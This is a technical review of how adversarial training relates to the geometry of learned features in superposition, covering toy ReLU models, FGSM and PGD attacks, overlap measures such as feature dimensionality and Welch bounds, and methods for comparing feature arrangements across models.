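# Adversarial robustness and the geometry of learned features: what changes, and how it is measured

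## Features, superposition and adversarial training

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. The geometry of learned features is the arrangement of the directions inside a neural network that represent properties of the input. One hypothesis is that networks are easy to fool partly because these directions overlap. If so, training a network to resist attacks should measurably change the directions.

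### Features as directions

A layer of a neural network turns each input into a list of $n$ numbers, its activation vector, which one can picture as a point in $n$-dimensional space. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, often suppose that each property a network represents (fur in a photograph, a sentence being in French) corresponds to a fixed direction in that space. The activation vector is then a weighted sum,

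$$h = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_m v_m,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$, its activation, is how strongly the feature is present. Only this last step has to be linear. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out, the features themselves are almost certainly complicated, nonlinear functions of the input. Support for the picture comes partly from interventions: Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, cite work in which pushing activations along such a direction changes a model's output.

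A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions ($m > n$) must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Networks commonly have more features than dimensions. For example, ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 classes from a vector of 512 numbers.

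Overlap alone does not make features usable, so *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires, in its definition of superposition, that a single decoder can recover each feature to within some tolerance. The paper distinguishes superposition from the way individual neurons often respond to several unrelated properties. Such responses are poor evidence of overlap because they occur whenever the feature directions are tilted away from the neuron axes, even if those directions are all perpendicular to each other.

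The simplest way to read feature $j$ is to take the inner product of the activation vector with $v_j$. For directions of length one,

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference from every other active feature, each contributing in proportion to the inner product between its direction and $v_j$. For unit vectors, this inner product is the cosine of the angle between them.

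Three features can be represented in a plane by unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that every pair has inner product −0.5. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative values come entirely from interference, and if activations are never negative, a decoder can set them to zero. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the readouts become 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Setting the negative readout to zero still gives the correct value for feature 3, but the readouts for features 1 and 2 are half their true values.

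### The ReLU toy model

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network. Most controlled experiments therefore use a miniature network, introduced by Elhage and colleagues, whose features the experimenter picks in advance. The input $x$ is itself a list of $m$ feature values. A matrix $W$ with $n$ rows and $m$ columns squeezes it into $n$ numbers, and the transpose of the same matrix tries to rebuild the list:

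$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, and $b$ is a list of learned offsets, or biases. Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, so the geometry can be read directly from the weights. The $m$ by $m$ Gram matrix $W^\top W$ contains all the inner products between these directions. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$. The original version weights each feature's error by an importance. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) makes all features equally important, which leaves plain mean squared error. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The models are small. Gorton and Lewis use 100 features in 20 dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues use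 400 in 30 for their main geometric experiments.

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. Adapting an earlier result on linear networks, Elhage and colleagues show that the loss then behaves like

$$\sum_i (1 - \|w_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

when all features matter equally. Representing another feature lowers the first sum, but once the dimensions are full the added interference costs at least as much as the feature is worth.

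Sparsity and the ReLU together change the bargain. If each of the three features in the plane is active 5% of the time, exactly one is active in about 13.5% of inputs and two or more collide in only 0.7%. At 50% activity, half of all inputs contain a collision. So with sparse features the loss depends mostly on inputs where a single feature is active, and for those (taking the active feature at value 1) the interference term becomes

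$$\sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2.$$

A negative inner product now adds nothing, since the ReLU wipes it out.

The extreme case is the antipodal pair, two features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, $W = [1, -1]$. The hidden value is $x_1 - x_2$. If the features never occur together, its positive part recovers the first feature perfectly and its negative part recovers the second. When both equal 1, they cancel and the model outputs zero for both. Shi and colleagues state that, for two features in one dimension, the share of variance a ReLU decoder fails to explain goes to zero as the features become sparser, while any linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained.

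Positive interference does more harm than negative interference. If five features are arranged in the plane as a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have an inner product of 0.31, so one feature at full strength makes both its neighbours read 0.31, and the ReLU lets that through. A negative bias can bring the neighbours to zero, but it also reduces the true signal, so the directions have to grow longer to compensate. To remove the interference and still return 1 for a feature at full strength, the squared length must rise from 1 to about 1.45, with a bias of −0.45. A feature at half strength then comes back as 0.28 even when no other feature is active, an error that an antipodal pair avoids. The models trained by Elhage and colleagues settle into antipodal pairs over a wide range of sparsity, and move to pentagons and other shapes only when features are rarer still.

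All of this bookkeeping assumes natural inputs, in which collisions are rare. An attacker is free to produce collisions on purpose.

### Attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input $x + \delta$ that the model gets wrong even though the perturbation $\delta$ is too small to change the right answer. Two limits on the size of $\delta$ are standard. An $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ caps the change to any single number in the input at $\varepsilon$, while an $L_2$ budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. A picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift each number by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. If every number shifts by the full 8 steps, the perturbation's $L_2$ length is about 1.74. An $L_2$ budget of 1.74 would also let the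 attacker concentrate the whole perturbation in a few pixels.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple reason why such budgets suffice. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Shifting every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the result by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of inputs, while the $L_\infty$ size of the perturbation stays at $\varepsilon$. Many imperceptible changes add up to a large one. For a real network the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights, which yields the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

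$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big).$$

On images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, this single step with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ made one of the networks misclassify 89.4% of the attacked inputs.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a series of smaller gradient steps, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the result back inside the perturbation budget whenever it leaves it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD has been the default test since.

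The toy model has no classes, so an attack on it aims to increase the reconstruction error as much as possible. Gorton and Lewis limit the perturbation's $L_2$ norm to 10% of the average input norm. They add a little noise before taking one gradient step, because no gradient passes back through a ReLU whose output is zero.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. At each step one attacks the current model and trains on the result, usually alongside the clean input:

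$$L_{\text{train}} = \alpha\, L(x) + (1-\alpha)\, L(x_{\text{adv}}).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$, as do Gorton and Lewis in their toy models. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the adversarially trained network was also larger. Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean term and trained only on PGD examples, which amounts to minimising the worst loss within the budget. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand attack than to classify clean images.

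### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known explanation of adversarial examples. It attributes them to the data and does not address how features are arranged inside a network. The paper defines a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an input. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average, and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker perturbs each input as harmfully as the budget allows. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on clean data, but a small perturbation can reverse its correlation with the label. Standard training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust.

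"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which each training image is perturbed slightly so that a standard model assigns it to another class, then relabelled with that class. To a human, the whole training set looks mislabelled. A new network trained on it still scored 63.3% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set when the wrong classes were random, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data and 10% for guessing. It scored 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label, so that the robust features were consistently associated with the wrong class. The perturbations therefore carried real information about the classes.

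In an opposite, companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only what an adversarially trained model responds to. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. This result has held up less well than the first. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 2.0% accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that survive in the rebuilt images.

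Crawford and colleagues show that non-robust features do not account for every adversarial example, and Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that they did. Crawford and colleagues compare the attacked network with copies trained from other random starting points. Some perturbations barely change the copies' average output, and these "adversarial bugs" look like quirks of one particular set of weights. The researchers also built examples to leave the copies' output unchanged, and random crops, flips and colour shifts returned about 86% of these to the correct label. Under the same transformations, ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time. Bugs occur mostly in weak attacks, and adversarial training protects against them too.

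Research on adversarial robustness and research on superposition use the word "feature" in different senses. A non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues could have a direction perpendicular to all others and remain just as easy to attack, and a perfectly robust feature could be misread because other features overlap with it. Adversarial training might therefore change which features a network uses and leave their geometry much as it was, or it might mainly change the geometry.

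### Estimating features with a sparse autoencoder

Studying geometry outside toy models requires estimating the features first, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). SAEs are based on dictionary learning, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes as explaining dense vectors by sparse combinations of unknown vectors. In the version used in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025), the SAE takes an activation vector $h$, computes a longer list of non-negative numbers $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b)$, and rebuilds $h$ as $\sum_i z_i d_i$, where the learned directions $d_i$ make up the dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to $\sum_i |z_i|$, which pushes most of the $z_i$ to zero on any given input. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) expresses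 the hope that every true feature has a dictionary entry pointing in nearly the same direction. The entries are best treated as estimates, because Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Three claims to keep apart

If adversarial training changes a network's feature directions, the robust model may represent fewer features, the features it keeps may overlap less, or they may form a different pattern, with different pairs overlapping or with different signs. People tend to call any of these changes "less superposition".

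The total squared overlap between features and the arrangement of their directions can change independently, even in two dimensions. If four features in a plane form two antipodal pairs at right angles, each feature overlaps with exactly one other, at −1. If they lie at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, each overlaps with two others, at 0.71 in absolute value. Both arrangements have the same number of features and the same total squared overlap per feature, but the interference is all negative in the first and mostly positive in the second. A ReLU alone cannot remove the positive interference. Deleting one feature from the two antipodal pairs lowers the average total squared overlap per feature from 1 to 2/3, although none of the remaining directions moves.

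Published results on feature counts are mixed. Gorton and Lewis find that their robust toy models have fewer features per dimension than standard ones but a very similar geometry. Bereska and colleagues count features with SAEs and find that adversarial training can increase the number when the task is easy and the network is large, and reduce it when the task is hard or the network is small.

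## Measuring how feature directions are arranged

In a toy model, all questions about arrangement come down to the matrix $W$ and its Gram matrix $W^\top W$. With 100 features the Gram matrix contains 4,950 different pairs, too many to judge one by one. The usual measures compress them into one number per feature or one per model. What gets lost is often the sign of the overlaps, or whether a feature overlaps strongly with one other feature or weakly with many. (Networks whose features an SAE has to estimate need other measures.)

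Below, $w_i$ is the learned vector for feature $i$, and $\hat w_i = w_i / \|w_i\|$ is the unit vector in the same direction.

### Counting represented features

The length $\|w_i\|$ shows whether a toy model represents feature $i$ at all. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, it is close to 1 for represented features and close to 0 for ignored ones. Counting the represented features requires a cut-off, and the choice can matter. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, counts every feature with a length of at least 0.01. When feature $i$ alone is active, its readout before the bias and the ReLU is $\|w_i\|^2$ times its true value. A feature of length 0.02 therefore passes this cut-off, although its readout is only 0.04% of its true value (own calculation). The count is trustworthy if the lengths fall into two well-separated groups, which a histogram would show, but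 it does not measure how much the features overlap.

Features per dimension does without a cut-off:

$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \|w_i\|^2.$$

If represented features have length one and the rest have length zero, this quantity equals the number of represented features divided by the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues plot its reciprocal, dimensions per feature, against sparsity. The curve flattens at 1 and again at 1/2, and they found antipodal pairs in the weights at the lower plateau.

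The measure increases with both the number of features and their lengths, so it cannot be used to tell the two apart. Five features in two dimensions score 2.5 if they have length one, but 3.6 if they have the squared length of about 1.45 needed for the pentagon in the previous section. Likewise, 100 features with squared length 0.8 score the same as 80 features of length one (own calculations). A lower value after adversarial training can therefore mean that the model dropped features or that it shortened them, and only the individual lengths show which. The measure also does not depend on the angles between the directions.

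Gorton and Lewis print the denominator as $n$, which in their paper is the number of features, 100. But their remark that a value above 1 implies superposition makes sense only if they divided by the number of dimensions in the model, 20. Using the printed formula would therefore give values five times too small.

### Feature dimensionality

To find out how much a particular feature shares its direction, Elhage and colleagues project all the other features onto it and add up the squares, $\sum_{j \neq i} (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2$. The sum is zero for a feature perpendicular to all others. A value of 1 or more means that some group of other features can activate the direction as strongly as feature $i$ itself. Feature dimensionality turns this into a share:

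$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\|w_i\|^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

A feature with a dimension to itself has $D_i = 1$, each of two equal-length features pointing in opposite directions has $D_i = 1/2$, and an ignored feature counts as 0.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) study the same quantity, which they call "capacity", in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. They point out that it equals the squared correlation between a feature's true value $x_i$ and its linear readout $(W^\top W x)_i$. The readout is $\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j$, so for independent features with equal variance, its covariance with $x_i$ is proportional to $\|w_i\|^2$ and its variance to $\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$. Squaring the covariance and dividing by both variances gives $D_i$, which is therefore the fraction of the readout's variance that comes from the feature itself, before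 the ReLU is applied.

The dimensionalities of all features add up to at most $n$. To see why, let $A = WW^\top$ and suppose that $W$ uses all $n$ dimensions. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|w_i\|^4 \le (w_i^\top A\, w_i)(w_i^\top A^{-1} w_i).$$

The first factor on the right is $\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$, so $D_i \le w_i^\top A^{-1} w_i$, and summing over all features bounds the total dimensionality by $\mathrm{tr}(A^{-1}A) = n$ (own derivation; Scherlis and colleagues prove the same bound). The total reaches $n$ only if every $w_i$ is an eigenvector of $A$. The features then fall into blocks that occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces, so only features in the same block can interfere with each other. Within a block, the directions spread evenly over the available dimensions, and their dimensionalities add up to the dimension of the block. Scherlis and colleagues prove that every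 arrangement whose total reaches $n$ has this form.

This explains why the dimensionalities in Elhage and colleagues' models cluster at particular fractions. If the features of a block are equivalent, each has a dimensionality equal to the block's dimension divided by its number of features: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an antipodal pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism (eight features in three dimensions). The values can also show that a shape consists of two blocks. In a triangular bipyramid, three of the five features have 2/3 and two have 1/2, rather than 3/5 each, because the shape combines a triangle with an antipodal pair perpendicular to it.

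However, the fraction does not determine the shape. Every feature has $D_i = 1/2$ in any evenly spread block with twice as many features as dimensions. This includes both four-feature arrangements from the previous section, the two antipodal pairs and the four directions 45 degrees apart. Block size also depends on the model. In the toy model of Scherlis and colleagues, whose neurons square their input, all partially represented features form one large block, whereas the model of Elhage and colleagues often forms many small ones. Scherlis and colleagues interpret a wide region of values near 1/2 in the latter model as presumably antipodal pairs. This is reasonable given what Elhage and colleagues had seen in the weights, but it could not be inferred from the values alone. Antipodal pairs can also have values other than 1/2. If one member has length 1 and the other 0.5, their dimensionalities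 are 0.8 and 0.2 (own calculation).

### Average overlap and overlap graphs

Cosines remove the effect of length. Stevinson and colleagues summarise them by the mean absolute cosine over all pairs,

$$I = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\hat w_i \cdot \hat w_j|.$$

The average overlap $I$ has been applied to the class directions of classifiers, but it works for any set of directions if features the model doesn't represent are left out. Such a feature may still have a tiny nonzero vector because of numerical error, and scaling that vector to length one makes it count as much as any other direction. Averaging also hides whether the overlap is concentrated in a small share of the pairs. If each feature overlaps completely with one other and with nothing else, $I$ is still close to zero when the number of features $m$ is large.

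Drawing the features as a graph preserves more of the structure. Elhage and colleagues draw one node per feature and weight each edge by $|w_i \cdot w_j|$, while Gorton and Lewis use $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$. Features in separate pieces of the graph are perpendicular to each other, so an antipodal pair appears as two nodes joined only to each other, and a pentagon as a separate cluster of five. Squaring makes weak overlaps hard to see, since an inner product of 0.2 becomes an edge of weight 0.04. Gorton and Lewis describe the graphs of their standard and robust models as "strikingly similar", but they report no similarity score, so readers have to judge the resemblance by eye.

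All the overlap measures so far use squares or absolute values, so they do not change when a feature's direction is reversed. An example that Stevinson and colleagues use to make a point about matrix rank also shows what these measures can miss. In both of their models, classes 1 and 2 have perpendicular directions in a plane, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Class 3 points along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ in model A and along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ in model B. The cosines are 0, 0.71 and 0.71 in A, and 0, 0.71 and −0.71 in B. The two models have the same dimensionalities, mean absolute cosine and overlap graph. But an attack that moves the activation from class 1 towards class 2 leaves the score of class 3 unchanged in A and lowers it in B.

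The sign of an overlap matters even more in the ReLU toy model, where negative overlap does no harm as long as only one feature is active at a time. A simple remedy is to sum the squares of only the positive overlaps, $\sum_{j \neq i} \max(0,\, \hat w_i \cdot \hat w_j)^2$. This sum is zero for an antipodal pair, a triangle and a tetrahedron, and 0.19 for a pentagon (own calculation).

### The signed sum and a test for antipodal pairs

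Another way to keep the sign is to add the cosines as they stand:

$$s_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \hat w_i \cdot \hat w_j.$$

Elimadi averages this sum over the features that a model keeps and interprets values near −1 as evidence of antipodal pairs. (The printed formula uses $WW^\top$, which has one row per dimension, but a sum for each feature requires $W^\top W$.) Antipodal pairs give −1, but so do the other common shapes, as the table shows for directions of length one. The dimensionalities come from Elhage and colleagues, and the remaining columns were calculated for this report.

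| Arrangement | Features in dimensions | Cosines with the other features | $D_i$ | Signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 in 1 | −1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Triangle | 3 in 2 | −0.5, −0.5 | 2/3 | −1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 | −0.33, −0.33, −0.33 | 3/4 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 0.31, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 | 2/5 | −1 |

The last column is no coincidence. If unit vectors add up to zero, so does the inner product of their sum with any one of them:

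$$0 = \hat w_i \cdot \sum_j \hat w_j = 1 + s_i.$$

Every set of unit vectors that adds up to zero therefore has $s_i = -1$ for each member. The same holds for any collection of such sets in perpendicular subspaces, so $s_i$ cannot distinguish a model whose features are all arranged in triangles from one whose features are all arranged in antipodal pairs.

Averaged over all features, the signed sum equals $\|\sum_j \hat w_j\|^2/m - 1$. This average is never below −1 and equals −1 only when the unit vectors $\hat w_j$ sum to zero, so it measures how well the directions balance around the origin. A single feature can have a lower sum. For example, its sum is −2 if two other features point in exactly the opposite direction and the rest are perpendicular to it. The two features in an antipodal pair can also have sums other than −1, because any overlap with the other features enters their sums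 with opposite signs. If the other features add 0.4 to one sum, they subtract 0.4 from the other, giving −0.6 and −1.4. A sum of zero is also ambiguous, since the feature may be perpendicular to all others or have large overlaps that cancel (own calculations).

A test that does identify antipodal pairs has to look at individual cosines. After discarding unrepresented features, one checks for each remaining feature that

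- exactly one other feature has a cosine near −1 with it, say below −0.9, and
- its squared cosines with all the rest add up to almost nothing, say less than 0.05.

Studies should report the share of represented features that pass, preferably at several thresholds. Only the first row of the table passes. The pentagon fails because each feature has two near-opposites, both at −0.81, and the triangle and tetrahedron fail because no cosine goes below −0.5. Random directions are unlikely to pass at these thresholds. A feature's most negative cosine with 99 random directions in 20 dimensions is typically about −0.53, and the squared cosines add up to about 5 (own calculations).

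When features have equal length, $D_i = 1/(1 + \sum_{j\neq i} (\hat w_i \cdot \hat w_j)^2)$, so a dimensionality of 1/2 means that the squared cosines with other features add up to 1. If one other feature has a cosine of −1 with feature $i$, it accounts for that whole total, so the rest must be orthogonal to feature $i$. A dimensionality near 1/2 and a most negative cosine near −1 are together sufficient to identify this arrangement, but neither is sufficient alone.

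### The floor on overlap

The amount of overlap that $m$ unit vectors in $n$ dimensions cannot avoid depends on $m$. The bound follows from the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix $G$ of the unit vectors. Each diagonal entry of $G$ is 1, so the eigenvalues add up to $m$, and at most $n$ of them differ from zero. As *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018) sets out, the sum of all squared inner products equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when $n$ eigenvalues share the total equally:

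$$\sum_{i,j} (\hat w_i \cdot \hat w_j)^2 = \mathrm{tr}\, G^2 = \sum_k \lambda_k^2 \ge \frac{m^2}{n}.$$

Each vector contributes 1 through its inner product with itself. Subtracting these $m$ terms and dividing by the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs that remain gives

$$\text{mean squared cosine} \ge \frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}.$$

*Continuous Welch bounds with Applications* (2021) traces the inequality to a theorem that L. Welch proved in 1974. For $n = 20$, the square root of the floor is 0.20 at $m = 100$, 0.16 at $m = 40$ and 0.13 at $m = 30$ (own calculations). If a model keeps its directions spread as well as possible, its root-mean-square overlap will fall by about a fifth when it drops from 100 features to 40. That fall would not be evidence that training had found a better arrangement for the remaining features.

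The effect is larger if the average runs over the full Gram matrix, because each dropped feature then contributes a row and a column of zeros. Gorton and Lewis report that the mean off-diagonal interference of a standard toy model was about twice that of a robust one, but their paper does not define the average. If it is a mean of squares over the full matrix, and if the represented features have length one and their overlap is at the floor, reducing their number from 60 to 46 would be enough to halve it (own calculation). Restricting the average to represented features and dividing it by the floor for their number separates the effect of having fewer features from that of having less overlap. Where lengths vary considerably, the same argument gives $\sum_{i,j}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \ge \|W\|_F^4/n$. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) also covers vectors of any non-zero length.

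Reaching the floor does not reveal the arrangement either. According to *Asymptotic Frame Theory for Analog Coding* (2021), a set of unit vectors reaches it exactly when $\sum_i \hat w_i \hat w_i^\top = (m/n)\,I$. Such a set, called a tight frame, covers all directions of the space evenly. All four shapes in the table are tight frames, and so is any union of complete sets of perpendicular axes. According to the same paper, the bound's weakness is that it measures the set only as a whole.

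The largest overlap in the set is at least the square root of the floor above, $\max_{i \neq j} |\hat w_i \cdot \hat w_j| \ge \sqrt{(m-n)/(n(m-1))}$ (*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, 2026). This limit is harder to reach than the floor on the mean square, because it requires a tight frame in which every pair has the same absolute cosine, as in a triangle or a tetrahedron (*Analog Coding Frame-work*, 2018). Such sets exist only for some combinations of $m$ and $n$, and *A Delsarte-Style Proof of the Bukh-Cox Bound* (2019) describes it as an open question which ones. A pentagon reaches the floor on the mean square, with a root-mean-square overlap of 0.61, but its largest absolute cosine is 0.81 (own calculation).

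### Why two averages can disagree

Forty features in 20 dimensions can form 20 antipodal pairs, each with a dimension of its own. Each feature then has a cosine of −1 with its partner and 0 with the other 38 features. The mean squared cosine is 1/39, or 0.026, which is the minimum possible. The mean absolute cosine is also 1/39, because squaring changes neither 0 nor 1.

The 40 features could instead be the 20 coordinate axes and 20 other mutually perpendicular directions, each with a cosine of +0.22 or −0.22 with every axis. (Rescaling the rows of a 20 by 20 Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1, gives such a set.) This is a union of two sets of axes, so it too meets the floor, but its mean absolute cosine is more than four times as large.

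| 40 unit vectors in 20 dimensions | Root-mean-square cosine | Mean absolute cosine | $D_i$ | Most negative cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty antipodal pairs | 0.160 | 0.026 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Two sets of axes | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.50 | −0.22 |
| Random directions | 0.224 | 0.181 | about 0.35 | about −0.46 |

(All values are own calculations.)

The two averages give different results because they weight large overlaps differently. A cosine's absolute value is at most 1, so its square is never larger than its absolute value, and the mean absolute cosine is at least the mean square. It is also at most the square root of the mean square. When the mean square is at its floor for 40 features, the mean absolute cosine can lie anywhere between 0.026 and 0.160. Antipodal pairs give the lowest value because each feature overlaps only with its partner, while equal overlap among all pairs would give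 the highest.

A change in the mean absolute cosine is therefore hard to interpret on its own. If the second arrangement became the first in a robust model, the measure would drop by more than three quarters, even though the number of features, their dimensionalities and their total squared overlap all stayed the same. Someone who saw only this measure could easily mistake the change of pattern for a reduction in overlap.

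Each average also corresponds to a type of attack budget. In the toy model, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the linear readout of feature $i$ by $\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)\,\delta_j$. With an $L_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the largest possible change is $\varepsilon$ times the square root of the sum of the squared dot products, which is $1.41\varepsilon$ for both arrangements. With an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, it is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of their absolute values, which is $2\varepsilon$ for the antipodal pairs and $5.5\varepsilon$ for the two sets of axes (own calculation).

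### Comparing arrangements between models

Two models can have the same geometry and completely different weights. If $O$ is any rotation of the $n$-dimensional space, then $(OW)^\top(OW) = W^\top W$, and Elhage and colleagues point out that the rotated toy model behaves identically. Comparing $W$ entry by entry across models is therefore meaningless, but the cosines between features can be compared because rotation doesn't change them.

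To compare two models, Stevinson and colleagues compute the Pearson correlation between the $m(m-1)/2$ cosines above the diagonal of one model's cosine matrix and the corresponding cosines in the other's. A score of 1 means that feature pairs have the same relative overlaps in both models. They trained ten copies of a small classifier from different random starting points under each of three conditions, which gives 45 pairs of copies per condition. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the average score was 0.17 when the inputs for different classes were independent, 0.25 when they were coupled in pairs, and 0.80 when classes arranged in a ring tended to be active together with their neighbours.

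This score depends on which features overlap. Suppose two models both store 40 features as twenty antipodal pairs, but each model chose its partners at random. The expected correlation between their cosine matrices is zero (own calculation), even though the two graphs are identical without labels. When features are independent and equally important, no choice of partners is better than another, so a low score between a standard and a robust model would be unsurprising. To test whether the models share the same pattern, the comparison has to ignore labels. It can use the distribution of all cosines, the distribution of $D_i$, the block sizes and the share of features that pass the antipodal test. If the robust model has dropped features, the matched correlation should include only those that both models represent.

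Both kinds of comparison need a baseline from random directions. In 20 dimensions, random directions have a root-mean-square cosine of 0.22 regardless of how many there are, and the lowest possible value for 100 features is 0.20, only a tenth below that. Stevinson and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, and when the ten class directions had to fit into a plane, their mean absolute cosine was 0.61. That figure mostly reflects the width of the layer, because random directions in a plane average 0.64 and ten evenly spaced ones 0.61. In ten dimensions, the trained value was 0.12 and the random value is 0.26, which shows that training pushed the directions apart (own calculations of the baselines).

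Stevinson and colleagues use random Gaussian weights as the baseline for the matched correlation in their image classifiers. The same baseline would be useful for the small models. Correlations between independent random sets of 90 directions in 30 dimensions should typically differ from zero by only about 0.016 (own calculation), so even the 0.17 for independent inputs is well above chance. Shuffling the class labels of one model and recomputing the score would help explain why.

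Finally, comparing a single pair of models is not enough, because training does not always produce the same geometry. Elhage and colleagues fitted five features in two dimensions and varied how rare one of them was. When that feature was active about 2.5 times less often than the others, the best solution switched from a pentagon to two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature left out. Gradient descent has trouble moving between these arrangements and often stopped at the worse one, so they fitted each model several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. That run shows which arrangement best meets the training objective, but the spread over all runs is needed to show what training usually produces.

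A comparison of standard and robust models therefore needs several seeds of each. A correlation of 0.3 between a standard and a robust model suggests a rearrangement if pairs of standard models correlate at 0.9, but it is very little evidence of one if those pairs also correlate at 0.3.

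## Why theory expects robustness and geometry to be linked

In the toy model, output $i$ is the ReLU of

$$\|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,x_j + b_i.$$

On ordinary inputs only a few features are active, so the interference term is usually small. A slightly negative bias $b_i$ then keeps output $i$ at zero when feature $i$ is absent. But an attacker can change every $x_j$ a little, choosing the sign of each change so that it raises output $i$.

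Suppose that feature $i$ is absent, that its bias is −0.3, and that it has an overlap of +0.2 or −0.2 with each of 99 other features. If one of those features appears at full strength, it adds at most 0.2, and the output stays at zero. If an attacker instead shifts each of the 99 by 0.05 in whichever direction raises the output, each shift adds 0.01 and together they add 0.99. The output rises to 0.69, as if the missing feature were strongly present. This perturbation has an $L_2$ length of about 0.5. A perturbation of the same length applied to $x_i$ alone would raise the output to only 0.2 (own calculations).

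Gorton and Lewis use this mechanism to explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise. The features the attacker pushes may have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. They also expect the damage to grow with depth, because false activations in one layer become inputs to the next, where the attacker can exploit overlap again. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition is the best solution for sparse data even with unlimited training examples, so more data would not remove the weakness.

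### The best attack on a classifier

Stevinson and colleagues derive the best attack exactly for a linear classifier with a narrow hidden layer. An encoder matrix $W_e$ maps the input to $h = W_e x$, and the score of class $c$ is $z_c = w_c \cdot h$, where $w_c$ is the direction of that class. To make the model prefer class $k$ to class $j$, the attacker has to increase the margin $z_k - z_j$. A perturbation $\delta$ moves $h$ by $W_e\delta$, so it changes the margin by

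$$(w_k - w_j)^\top W_e\,\delta.$$

This is the inner product of $\delta$ with the vector $W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is largest for a given $L_2$ length when $\delta$ points along that vector:

$$\delta^\star = \varepsilon\,\frac{W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)}{\|W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)\|_2}.$$

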